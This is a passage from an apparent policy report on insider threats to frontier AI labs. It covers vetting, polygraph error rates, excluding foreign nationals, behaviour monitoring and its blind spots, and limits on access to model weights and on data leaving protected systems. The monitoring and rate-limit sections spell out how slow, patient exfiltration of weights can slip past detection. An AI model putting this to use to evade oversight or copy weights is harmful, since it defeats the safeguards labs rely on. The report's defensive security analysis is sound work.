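At the middle rate, a lab with 1,000 staff has about a 95 percent chance of employing no insider. The sensitive test would still fail about 160 people. The strict test would fail about four, but an insider would have an 80 percent chance of passing it.

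Doctors who screen for a rare disease face the same problem, and they usually give everyone who tests positive a better test. The committee pointed out that there is no better test to give people who fail a polygraph. It advised agencies that use polygraphs to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. SEAD-4 similarly forbids adjudicators to act against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts.

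The polygraph has some value apart from its accuracy, because people who believe it works may confess or decide not to apply. But the committee warned that managers who trust it too much may relax other precautions. Before the committee had finished its work, Congress ordered the Energy Department to write new polygraph rules that took its findings into account. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) was still setting out options that ranged from expanding the programme to ending polygraph screening.

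Some researchers prefer the Concealed Information Test. *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample* explains that the test checks whether a suspect recognizes details that only someone involved in the crime would know, such as the colour of a stolen bag. It might help after a theft, but it can't help with screening because the examiner needs a known crime to ask about.

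Most labs cannot screen staff with a polygraph, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from doing so, although it allows some tests during investigations of actual losses. The same arithmetic applies to anything a lab might use instead, including interviews, personality questionnaires and software that scores employees for risk. A method that wrongly flags even 1 percent of loyal people would flag ten in a staff of 1,000, probably with no insider among them.

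### People who change after they are hired

A check at hiring can only find people who are already disloyal, and Martin and Mercer found that most known insiders became disloyal after joining. If we guess that one insider in four arrives disloyal, and generously assume that the check catches 80 percent of those, it would stop one insider in five.

Repeating the check helps catch people who become disloyal later, but it also repeats the errors. If a lab ran a test every year that wrongly failed 16 percent of loyal people, as in the committee's sensitive setting, and each year's mistakes were independent, 58 percent of loyal staff would fail at least once in five years. In practice the same nervous people would probably fail repeatedly, so fewer people would come under suspicion, but it would be very hard on those who did.

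The US government has been moving from periodic reviews to "continuous vetting", in which computers constantly check records and alert an official to possible problems. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most federal background investigations, announced in *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) that it would no longer reinvestigate contractors with clearances at regular intervals. These contractors instead fill in a new questionnaire every five years. The Energy Department also reinvestigates someone only after an alert, according to the Information Security Oversight Office.

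The automated checks cover seven categories of data, mainly criminal, financial, travel and terrorism records. They should find an arrest or a new debt much sooner than a review every five or ten years would. But an employee who slowly comes to believe that their employer is dangerous may leave no sign of it in these records, so no alert would prompt an investigator to talk to their colleagues. Ending scheduled reinvestigations may therefore make this kind of insider slightly harder to catch, though the old reviews didn't catch Montes.

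### Proposals for AI labs

A lab can't get security clearances for its researchers on its own. According to RAND's guidance for applicants, a person needs a government agency as a sponsor and a job that requires classified information. Model weights belong to a company and are not normally classified. Clearances are also generally limited to US citizens, which would exclude many of the people who build the models.

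*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a private substitute. This preliminary draft, written for a nonprofit task force that drew on advice from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, describes how a lab could reach RAND's highest security level. It assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate work at SenL-1 to custody of the weights at SenL-5.

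| Level | Checks before access | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Questionnaire and basic checks, deeper at SenL-2 | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Questionnaire and deeper checks | Also reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and references | Also giving notice of travel and accepting that sensitive actions need two people |
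| SenL-5 | Also interviews with the employee and references | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire, and the lab would check the answers against sources that private companies can lawfully use. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and also when someone moved to a more sensitive job or monitoring turned up a concern. On paper, this schedule is stricter than the one for contractors with clearances, who update their questionnaires only every five years.

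Thiergart and colleagues doubt that vetting would be enough. They call private vetting "inherently limited", and the first open question they list is whether it can suffice at this level. They imagine a state mounting a top-priority operation, which could choose a recruit with a real degree, real references and no criminal record. A lab's checks would confirm all of these. Intelligence or a tip from someone who knew exposed most of the long-serving spies described earlier, and a company's background checkers can't search an intelligence agency's files.

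Federal agencies might be willing to help labs with vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting, shared intelligence about threats and help with securing data centres. The memorandum doesn't oblige any agency to vet anyone, or any lab to accept the help.

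In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a more regular arrangement, in which DCSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would develop screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, and lawmakers would adjust employment law where necessary. He cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. Federal rules already require the private companies that run nuclear power plants to investigate workers, with criminal record checks and a psychological assessment, before giving them unescorted access. Those rules were written mainly to prevent sabotage, but they show that a private employer can vet its staff under federal supervision.

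Defence contractors and chip makers use "technology control plans", written rules on who may see export-controlled technology and under what conditions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recommends that labs adopt such plans and base each person's checks on how much harm their access could do. Most employees would need little more than checks of their immigration status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would get a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face a review close to SEAD-4, including questions about money and foreign loyalties.

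Concentrating vetting on those few people makes sense because it spends the money where a betrayal would do the most harm and exposes fewer loyal employees to false suspicion. It does little to protect algorithmic insights, which many people besides the custodians of the weights know.

### Money, delay and the law

The investigations themselves are cheap by a frontier lab's standards. According to *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, DCSA charges $5,890 for a Top Secret clearance investigation and $455 for a Secret one. Continuous vetting adds $91.80 per person a year, according to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*, and DCSA (2025) says its prices will not rise in fiscal year 2027. If a lab could buy Top Secret investigations and continuous vetting for 1,000 people, it would pay about $5.9 million at the start and $92,000 a year afterwards.

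Vetting can take months. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that initial Top Secret clearances got slower from 2022 to 2025. Top Secret investigations took an average of 57 days in early 2026, down from 163 in the spring of 2025. But an investigation is only one stage, and *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs* puts the whole process for high-risk cases at 205 days in late 2025, against a target of 75. When investigators sped up, they also sent more cases to the adjudicators, who decide whether to grant clearance, than the adjudicators could handle. By March 2026 there was a backlog of 3,000 cases at the Top Secret level and 9,000 at the Secret level.

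At a frontier lab, a 205-day wait could take up more than a quarter of an employee's stay, since many leave within two years. A lab could start new staff on less sensitive work or on provisional access, which Thiergart and colleagues allow if the lab adds other safeguards. A researcher with several offers might prefer an employer that doesn't require them to wait or to list their foreign friends.

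California law is a more awkward obstacle. An employer there that pays an outside firm for an investigative report on someone must describe the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission and let them ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Just Security suggests that federal agencies could keep the sensitive material and give the lab only a recommendation about access, or that Congress could override the state's disclosure rules for a short list of sensitive jobs.

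Both remedies would make it harder for the employee to correct a mistake, and mistakes are common enough to matter. Before the Defense Department can deny a contractor's employee a clearance, lawyers in its hearings office review the written reasons. In one year they reviewed 1,024 of these documents and rejected 90, about 9 percent, for factual or legal errors, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. An engineer who lost access to the weights on a confidential recommendation might never learn that the agency had confused them with someone else. A lab seeking federal help should therefore also want an appeal process.

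Discrimination law also limits how a lab can vet people. SEAD-4 rules out discrimination by national origin in clearance decisions, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids it in ordinary employment, with an exception for jobs that the government has restricted on national security grounds. Immigration law protects permanent residents and refugees from some kinds of discrimination over citizenship. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents while checking its compliance with export rules. A lab therefore risks breaking the law if it prefers citizens on general security grounds.

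### Should labs exclude foreign nationals?

On June 12, 2026, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. After two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the order on June 30. Just Security notes that the government could issue a similar order for any lab's models. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, until the industry objected.

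The legal basis for such orders is older than the AI industry. If a company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its California office, US law treats that as an export to China. The law's definition of "foreign person" excludes permanent residents and people with asylum, as well as naturalized citizens.

Some evidence supports exclusion. In Nowrasteh's data, a foreign-born person was about six times as likely as someone born in the United States to be an identified spy in a given year (about 1 in 2.2 million compared with 1 in 13.1 million). A foreign government can pressure an employee's relatives who live under its control, and Chinese law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. American investigators can't easily interview a person's old neighbours in Beijing. Ding and Alfozan, two of the three engineers in the recent AI cases, are foreign nationals,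 though nobody has proved that either acted for a foreign government.

The main argument against a ban is that it would exclude many loyal people. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to a Georgetown University research centre cited by Just Security. If 70 percent of one lab's staff were born abroad and the sixfold difference held there too, then at the middle rate used earlier, about one foreign-born employee in 15,000 would turn against the lab over five years. Excluding everyone born abroad would prevent most of the expected betrayals, but the lab would turn away about 15,000 loyal people for each betrayal it prevented.

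The sixfold difference probably overstates the difference at a lab. Nowrasteh's count includes the arms export cases, and he calculated his rates over whole populations, although immigrants make up a large share of the engineers who have technical secrets to sell. He concluded that the danger justified keeping out individuals whom the government had reason to suspect, but not banning immigration from China.

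Researchers whom American labs reject will not stop working on AI. China recruits abroad through government programmes and would welcome many of them. They would lawfully take everything they had learned with them, so a ban meant to reduce the risk of know-how leaking could guarantee that it leaks. A ban on foreign persons would also miss American citizens. Philby was British, and most of the American agencies that employed the other long-serving spies were betrayed by American citizens. The ban would not have applied to Rocha, who was born in Colombia but had become an American citizen.

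The alternative is to judge each person's contacts and conduct. In some circumstances, US arms export rules already let a company give foreign employees access to military technology if it screens them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, business ties, or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. Just Security favours the same approach for labs, but accepts that some jobs would still need a licence for each foreign employee. It also accepts that Chinese nationals would have to stay out of some work, such as tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, though they could still use the models for other things.

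Vetting people by their foreign contacts is fairer than a ban and wastes much less talent, but it still depends on nationality more than its supporters suggest. A researcher who phones her parents in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and so does nearly everyone else who grew up in China. If reviewers count such calls against people, the test becomes a slower way of excluding Chinese people. If they ignore the calls, they have to rely on subtler signs, such as an undeclared payment or a hidden contact. Neither approach would identify an American with no foreign ties who had privately decided that the weights belonged to everyone.

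## Can monitoring catch them once they are inside?

Someone who passes vetting can still give themselves away at work. Many organizations with valuable secrets run an insider-threat programme, in which colleagues report worrying behaviour and software records what people do on the organization's systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for protecting the methods behind AI models, and introduce a formal programme at the third. These programmes are best at detecting people who are in trouble or who suddenly change their habits, so they may miss an employee who has been calmly passing on information since their first month.

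### The critical path

Most of these programmes are based on the critical path, a theory Shaw and Sellers set out in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal. An employee starts with some personal weakness, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group. Stress then makes things worse, for example from debts, a death in the family or a bad performance review. The employee starts behaving in worrying ways, and the organization responds badly, either by doing nothing or by acting so harshly that the person wants revenge. The risk grows as these factors accumulate. Few employees experience all of them, and good management can still turn back those who do. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, notes that researchers and practitioners have spent 20 years developing and reviewing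 the idea.

The evidence comes from people who were caught. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had trouble with alcohol. In another, 78 percent of insiders had had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 percent before they handed over secrets. Among insiders who attacked computer systems, 80 percent had already come to their organization's attention for things like lateness, arguments or security violations.

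These percentages are hard to interpret without the same figures for loyal staff. The bad experiences included poor reviews, stressful conditions and personal conflicts, which most people have at some point. If loyal employees each had a 30 percent chance of such an experience every year, 83 percent of them would have had at least one after five years, about the same share as among the spies.

Shaw and Sellers also apply the theory to three well-known people. Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British in 1780, had a record of fights, debts and insubordination. Aaron Alexis, who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, had a history of arrests and serious mental illness. The third, Chelsea Manning, most resembles a leaker at an AI lab. She was an Army intelligence analyst who gave WikiLeaks a huge collection of secret documents in 2010 because she thought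 the public should see them. A supervisor had recommended discharging her, and she had reacted violently to being counselled about her performance. The Army took away her weapon but not her access to classified systems.

So the critical path can describe someone who acts from belief, if that person is also visibly unhappy. It fits Norwood, Rocha and Montes much less well. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", which is hard to reconcile with Norwood, a secretary who quietly passed papers to Moscow for 35 years. They list Montes's coldness toward colleagues and her early exit from the Pentagon as worrying behaviour. They also mention her student year in Madrid, where they think Cuba may have recruited her. If US prosecutors are right that she first met the Cubans years later, in 1984, her year in Madrid was unrelated to her spying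 and looks suspicious only to someone who already knows she was a spy.

The theory's element of a poor organizational response fits Montes best, since two people doubted her and the DIA did almost nothing. The stress is harder to find, because American policy in Nicaragua upset her, and no personnel file records that kind of thing. At an AI lab, the equivalent might be a new military contract or a decision to weaken a safety rule, which would upset hundreds of people on the same day.

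Shaw and Sellers say that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established", and they offer the critical path mainly for assessing employees who have already attracted attention. Martin and Mercer agree that practitioners are still struggling to find reliable warning signs. It seems reasonable to use the critical path to decide which of five reported employees to look into first, but not to search a staff of 1,000 for someone nobody has reported.

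### Spies are steadier than leakers

A foreign intelligence service wants to keep its agents calm because an unstable spy makes mistakes. Wilder (2017), in *Why Spy Now?*, an essay for the same CIA journal, explains that handlers help their spies through personal crises, stop them from showing off online and reassure them that their work matters. People who leak to the public usually have nobody doing this for them. Many want attention, and Wilder thinks they tend to leak more and more until someone identifies them.

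In her account, spies and leakers start out much alike. Both have a weakness of personality, typically immaturity, grandiosity, narcissism or psychopathy. A crisis then makes them desperate, and they find somebody who wants what they have. She thinks the internet has changed this last step most, because a would-be leaker can now find a willing recipient in minutes.

Wilder limits this account to people who are serving themselves or who have been manipulated or coerced. In an endnote she sets aside "genuinely heroic" spies, whose personalities and crises she says are different. She is thinking of foreigners who help the CIA out of conviction. But Cuban intelligence could have described Montes the same way, so her account excludes many of the people who matter most here.

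Her contrast still suggests that monitoring is likely to miss an employee with a handler. A lone employee who posts confidential documents and enjoys the reaction will probably become more visible over time, but a handler is a professional who works to remove the signs that managers have learned to look for, which may make the employee less visible.

### What Jack Teixeira's supervisors saw

Jack Teixeira was an IT specialist at an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. For more than a year, beginning in early 2022, he shared top secret information, some of it about the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat service Discord. He seems to have leaked to impress them, not out of belief.

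The Air Force Inspector General investigated how Teixeira's unit had missed the leak. In September 2022 colleagues saw him taking notes on intelligence material, and a supervisor told him to stop. The next month he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing, and supervisors told him to stop digging into intelligence that his job didn't require. In January 2023 someone saw him reading such intelligence again. A few people knew about enough of these incidents to see a pattern, but they deliberately kept some of the details from security officials, in some cases because they feared the officials would overreact. The Inspector General concluded that a full report would probably have ended the leak several months earlier.

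Teixeira's supervisors knew he was looking for secrets, but investigators found no evidence that they knew he was giving them away (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The Air Force disciplined 15 people and removed some from command (WBUR, 2023). Teixeira was arrested in April 2023, pleaded guilty the following year and received a 15-year sentence.

Extra software would not have made those supervisors report what they had seen. They already knew about Teixeira's reading, and an alert about it might have gone to the same people. But software could have helped at night, when he worked in a very small crew, sometimes alone, and nobody checked what was printed. The unit needed basic printing records and staff who would use the information they had.

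Commanders invited support staff to weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand the purpose of their work. This made it less clear which information Teixeira needed to know and which he was merely allowed to hear, so his curiosity was harder to judge. The distinction is often even less clear at a frontier lab, where a researcher who asks detailed questions about another team's training run is usually just doing their job well.

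### How behaviour monitoring works

Monitoring software collects records of logins, file use, email and web visits, and works out what is usual for each person. A simple version scores each day like this:

score = (today's amount − the person's usual amount) ÷ the person's usual variation

If an engineer opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, then opening 90 in one day gives a score of 5, because 90 is five standard deviations above the average. When a score passes a set threshold, an analyst looks at the details, which may show that the engineer had a deadline, and decides whether to investigate further.

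Analysts' time largely determines where the threshold goes. If daily scores for one kind of activity follow a normal curve, a threshold of 3 flags one or two people a day among 1,000 innocent employees, and a threshold of 2 flags about 23. With 16 kinds of activity, the totals rise to about 22 and 364 flags a day. Employers therefore tend to set thresholds high, so modest changes in behaviour go unflagged.

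More advanced systems learn patterns across many activities at once. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record of someone's activity and then tries to reconstruct it. The network is trained on normal records, so a large error suggests that something unusual happened. Most of any record is blank, because most activities don't occur in most hours, so a network can score well just by predicting no activity. Beadles and Cain therefore scored separately whether an activity took place and how much of it there was. Brief attacks showed up mainly as activity where there was normally none. In longer attacks, the amount of activity also became informative, but random noise in the data made the amounts less reliable.

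Their network learned only from periods known to be innocent, which excluded each attack and the week on either side of it. A lab can't do that, because it doesn't know who is disloyal or when they started. Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the DIA, so any software that learned her habits there would have treated a spy's behaviour as normal.

### Why slow, authorized work looks normal

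People's jobs change, so the software's baseline for normal activity has to change too. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) lists this among the main obstacles to detecting insiders, because analysts who understand the organization have to keep adjusting the system. An adjustment that stops false alarms about a promotion can also hide a gradual change caused by theft. Comparing people with colleagues in the same job helps a little. It might have exposed Myers's reading about Cuba, but not Montes's, because her job was to analyze Cuba.

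Monitoring systems can also fail to connect clues that are spread over time. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested systems that give each person a risk score, raise it with every suspicious event and let it fade. Slower fading lets more clues add up, including innocent ones. When Canale increased the score's half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from about 10 to 120 a day. Even with a 24-hour half-life, less than a billionth of a score is left after a month, so this kind of system can't connect two clues a month apart. A lab worried about slow leaks needs a separate long-term record, such as how much sensitive data each person has taken in a year, and somebody to review it.

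Some leaks leave no computer record. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence gathering and weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly practical routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Software that records file access can show that a researcher read a document, but not what the researcher said about it afterwards.

### How well do current systems perform?

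Few organizations publish records of real insiders, so researchers mostly test monitoring systems on CERT, a collection of invented office records from Carnegie Mellon University. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one widely used version contains 32.8 million actions by 1,000 employees over 18 months. Experts added 7,316 malicious actions by 70 of those employees. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that CERT contains no chat threads, project tickets or descriptions of code changes, which modern offices produce in large numbers.

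The invented insiders are also unusually obvious. Some suddenly start working late, plug in removable drives and upload files to WikiLeaks. Others look for a new job and copy data before leaving, and the rest are angry system administrators who install spying software. All 70 change their behaviour, and none spends years doing the same authorized work while telling somebody else about it.

Results on CERT data therefore need some care. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reduced false alarms from about 80 a day to about 6. The paper describes the data as coming from a real enterprise, but it doesn't. In the sample, about one in every 79 days of an individual employee's activity was malicious, which is a very high rate. Even so, fewer than a quarter of the days that the most precise version flagged were malicious. Another method in the paper produced fewer than one false alarm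 every two days, but it found almost no insiders.

Canale's tests were broader. They used a simulated company, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems, with 200 people, 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. In some attacks an insider abused special privileges, and in one an employee's personal job loaded a production model's weights. Canale mainly counted how many attacks each method found before producing ten false alarms in a day, on the grounds that analysts' attention runs out first.

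*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports on 1,088 alerts that customers at 208 organizations graded. The alerts covered cyberattacks in general rather than insiders. Many of the false alarms came from legitimate administrators whose work resembled an attack.

| Method | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour baselines alone (Canale) | Simulated company | Found 56% of attacks, with 317 false alarms a day |
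| The same baselines, limited to ten false alarms a day (Canale) | Simulated company | Found 7% of attacks |
| Combined signals with AI review (Canale) | Simulated company | Found 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day |
| The same combined system, on attack types left out of its tuning (Canale) | Simulated company | Found 17% of attacks |
| Several methods, limited to ten false alarms a day (Canale) | Real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with staged attacks | Found staged attack activity only once |
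| Rules that combine several logs (*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*) | CERT, synthetic | Cut false alarms from about 80 to 6 a day |
| Microsoft's AI detection agent (*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*) | Real alerts, graded by customers | 80.1% of graded alerts were correct |

The rise from 7 to 61 percent shows how much it helps to combine clues about the same person from different systems. The fall to 17 percent is more worrying for a lab, because companies tune their software on known attacks, and there is no known case of a slow leak of weights to tune on. The Los Alamos result looks worse still, but those records covered only logins, so the methods had much less data to work with.

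Microsoft's 80 percent measures how often an alert was right, not how many attacks went unnoticed. It also comes from organizations that outsiders attack regularly. Canale's simulation had even more attacks, about 46 a day in the runs that tested the combined system. A lab might go years without an insider attack and still get false alarms throughout. Detection also gets harder as an organization grows. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks found by one of the better methods fell from 62 percent to 32 percent within the same limit on false alarms.

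AI can take over some of the analysts' work. *Rising From the Ashes* suggests that AI agents could learn what each person's role involves and explain why an event looks suspicious. When Canale let a language model dismiss alerts on its own, the model removed about 90 percent of the false ones. It also missed between 31 and 44 percent of the attacks that the earlier stages had found, because it dismissed every alert for them. The combined system in the table avoids most of these misses by sending the riskiest alerts straight to a person. Of the attacks left to the model, it missed none in the first three runs and four of 23 in the next three.

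In the same tests, every method with a manageable number of false alarms at first missed thefts that appeared only as a large volume of data in a single log. Canale then added a record of how much each user normally read from each database at each hour of the day, which caught 29 of the 39 such thefts without any extra false alarms. Canale wrote this fix after seeing the gap, so the result probably overstates how well it would work on new cases. Still, the simpler approach of counting how much data people take seems more likely to protect weights than trying to infer their intentions.

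### Leave, rotation, travel reports and marked documents

Banks often require staff to take two weeks off in a row, because many frauds need daily attention. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had taken only a few days off the previous year, and a replacement might have noticed the trades. Someone who copies a file has nothing to keep up afterwards, so compulsory leave at a lab would mainly help a stand-in discover odd permissions or a program that nobody could explain. It costs little and staff might like it, but it would rarely expose a person who passes on what they know.

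Job rotation could easily do harm, because it shows an insider more of the organization, as each move did for Fuchs, and can leave them with permissions they no longer need. It also limits how long anyone spends with the same secrets and gives a new manager a chance to notice something, but AI researchers already change employers often, so a lab would gain little by also moving them internally.

Requiring staff to report foreign travel and relationships mostly tests their honesty, as the vetting questionnaire does, and is just as little use against someone acting alone. If the allegations against Alfozan are true, such a rule would have required him either to tell OpenAI about his messages with a Saudi royal or to break the rule. But a company usually has no independent way to learn about a secret trip or friendship. For the highest levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also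 consider restricting researchers' travel and communication, which they expect to reshape how a lab operates. These restrictions would quickly affect researchers who meet and publish with people around the world.

A lab can also trace leaked documents by giving each reader a slightly different copy or recording who opens and prints each one. This works very well for identifying people who leak to the public. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed a secret report about Russian hacking to a news website. Records showed that six people had printed it, and that only Winner among them had emailed the website from her work computer. The FBI arrested her before the story appeared. Tracing helps much less against a spy, because a foreign government has no reason to show anyone the documents it receives. It wouldn't have helped with the reports that Montes typed from memory.

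### What monitoring costs

A lab can afford the analysts. If each false alarm takes an hour to check, 5.8 a day add up to about 2,100 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time job. Keeping that person alert after a thousand false alarms is harder. The analysts also become valuable targets, since they know what the lab watches and whom it suspects.

The more a lab monitors, the more it burdens employees who aren't leaking. Records of who copied a weight file reveal little about anyone's private life, but finding out what people believe would require much more intrusive monitoring. Wilder describes a 2017 proposal from an American intelligence and security association for software that checks employees' language on social media and elsewhere for stress and changes of mood. The association acknowledged that this might affect morale and civil liberties. At a lab where hundreds of people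 sign open letters, such software would mainly record the opinions of loyal employees.

Monitoring may even encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. Chase Thiel and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022 that, in a survey of more than 100 American employees, those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. Because employers might simply monitor their worst staff, the researchers also gave another 200 employees tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. Thiel and colleagues think that people who feel watched also feel less responsible for their own behaviour, and that fair treatment reduces the effect. Cheating on a small task is very different from giving away a model, so the experiment is weak evidence about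 spies, but it is a reason not to assume that more surveillance always means fewer violations.

Wilder's review of the research reaches a similar conclusion. Most people dislike surveillance but will accept some if they think it is fair and their employer explains what it collects and why. If it seems meant to control them, they become resentful and less loyal. Heavy monitoring also tends to drive away independent, questioning people and leave the cautious ones. Wilder's example is a programme the US government set up after the 2001 anthrax letters to screen scientists who handle dangerous germs. It looked for people who were stable, dependable and happy to follow rules. She doubted that anyone could measure those qualities reliably, and wondered whether a laboratory full of such people would make many discoveries.

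Frontier labs depend on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, so heavy monitoring may drive some of them away. Software that reads employees' messages is also unlikely to reassure someone who already fears that a few companies are gaining too much power. The best compromise is probably to monitor the systems that hold the weights very closely and the rest of the lab lightly. Few people have any reason to copy a weight file, so almost every attempt is worth asking about, and most staff would never be questioned.

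## How far do limits on access to the weights help?

Access limits restrict what every employee can take, so a lab can use them without knowing who might leak the weights or what anyone believes. They protect files rather than know-how, but weight files are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large.

### The steps of a theft

To steal a model, an insider has to reach a copy of the weights, read it in a usable form and move it somewhere the lab doesn't control. The table shows which of these steps each control blocks. It draws on RAND's benchmarks, which list the measures a lab would need at each security level, and on the design Thiergart and colleagues propose for the highest level.

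| Control | Step it blocks |
|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Reaching a copy at all |
| Weights only on central servers | Finding a stray copy that nobody is guarding |
| Access for one task, then withdrawn | Coming back to the weights later |
| Two-person rule | Acting alone |
| Isolated enclave | Sending the file to an outside network |
| Hardware encryption | Reading the file anywhere except on approved chips |
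| Outbound rate limit | Getting the whole file out while it is still useful |

At SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them through a connection that limits what comes back. If each person is 99.9 percent trustworthy, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that a group includes a thief falls from 26 percent for 300 people to 2 percent for 20.

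The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the lab cut that number to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. A small group is also easier to target, because a foreign intelligence service that learns who has access knows whom to approach.

Central storage matters because the least protected copy determines how safe the model is. At SL2, RAND requires the lab to keep weights on servers rather than laptops, but accepts that researchers may have made untracked copies. At SL3, the lab keeps a few managed copies for purposes such as training and research, and making another requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. The LLaMA and "miqu" leaks both involved copies that the developers had already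 sent to others, so controls on the developers' own servers could not have protected them.

Temporary access is the control best suited to an employee who stays for years, because it stops old permissions from building up. At SL3 nobody has permanent access, and people have to renew their permissions periodically. A researcher who needed the weights for a project in March would no longer have access in September. Temporary access restricts the custodians of the weights much less, because their work is ongoing.

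### Using the weights without being able to copy them

Because most work with a model doesn't involve reading its weights, RAND proposes that at SL3 even authorized users should access the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. One option lets users run the model or train it further through a small set of functions that the security team has checked. Another lets a researcher run any code on a protected server but strictly limits how much data comes out. The third is a room with no network connection, where people can use the weights however they like but can't bring electronic devices in or out.

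Thiergart and colleagues take isolation further, proposing a network with no outside connections for all of a lab's most sensitive work, with the weights in still more isolated "Weight Enclaves" inside it. Only systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train or run the model, would operate in an enclave. These systems would run only software the lab had tested and cryptographically signed. Two authorized people would have to be present whenever anyone was in the secure rooms, and anyone without the highest clearance would need an escort.

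Encryption normally protects a file in storage or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during use as well. The chip keeps the key inside a protected area, decrypts the weights only there and runs only approved code, so an administrator who controls the rest of the computer still can't read them. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was an important next step, although in mid-2024 the technology for AI chips was not ready for routine use. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and the manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks on the hardware. New protections have to be designed into a chip years before it goes on sale.

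For SL5, RAND suggests a sealed device that can run and fine-tune a model but has no function for releasing the weights. Banks and internet authorities already protect their most important encryption keys in a similar way. Nobody yet makes such a device for large AI models, but it would be the strongest of these controls against an insider, because no employee could use it to export the weights.

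### How low does an outbound limit have to be?

An outbound rate limit makes use of the size of the weights. The time needed to copy a file is:

time = file size ÷ cap

If a lab lets 10 gigabytes a day leave the protected system, a 1-terabyte file takes 100 days to copy out. That would seriously hinder a hacker who expects the lab to notice within a week, but an employee who plans to stay for years can wait that long.

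RAND advises defenders to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of the file. On that assumption, the thief might need only 100 gigabytes, which would take 10 days instead of 100. The next table applies that cap and the ones RAND suggests to both sizes.

| Cap | Time for the full terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 10 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5) | 20 months | 2 months |
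| 5% of the file size a year (SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the file size a year (SL3) | 100 years | 10 years |

The highest security level seems to have the loosest limit because these caps cover different things. The SL3 cap applies only to the protected server on which researchers run their own code. The SL4 cap covers every connection to the outside, and the hardware has to enforce it. At SL5 the weights are on a completely isolated network, and several people have to review anything that leaves, so the cap is only a last resort. The SL5 cap is also fixed at 50 gigabytes a month, which equals 5 percent of the weights a year only for a 12-terabyte model. A lab with a smaller model would need a lower cap.

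The SL4 row shows why the definition of size matters. A patient employee could easily spend two years on the theft. If the lab instead calculated its 5 percent limit from the effective size of 100 gigabytes, as RAND recommends, only 5 gigabytes a year could leave and the theft would take 20 years.

For the limit to bind, copying has to take longer than the model stays worth stealing:

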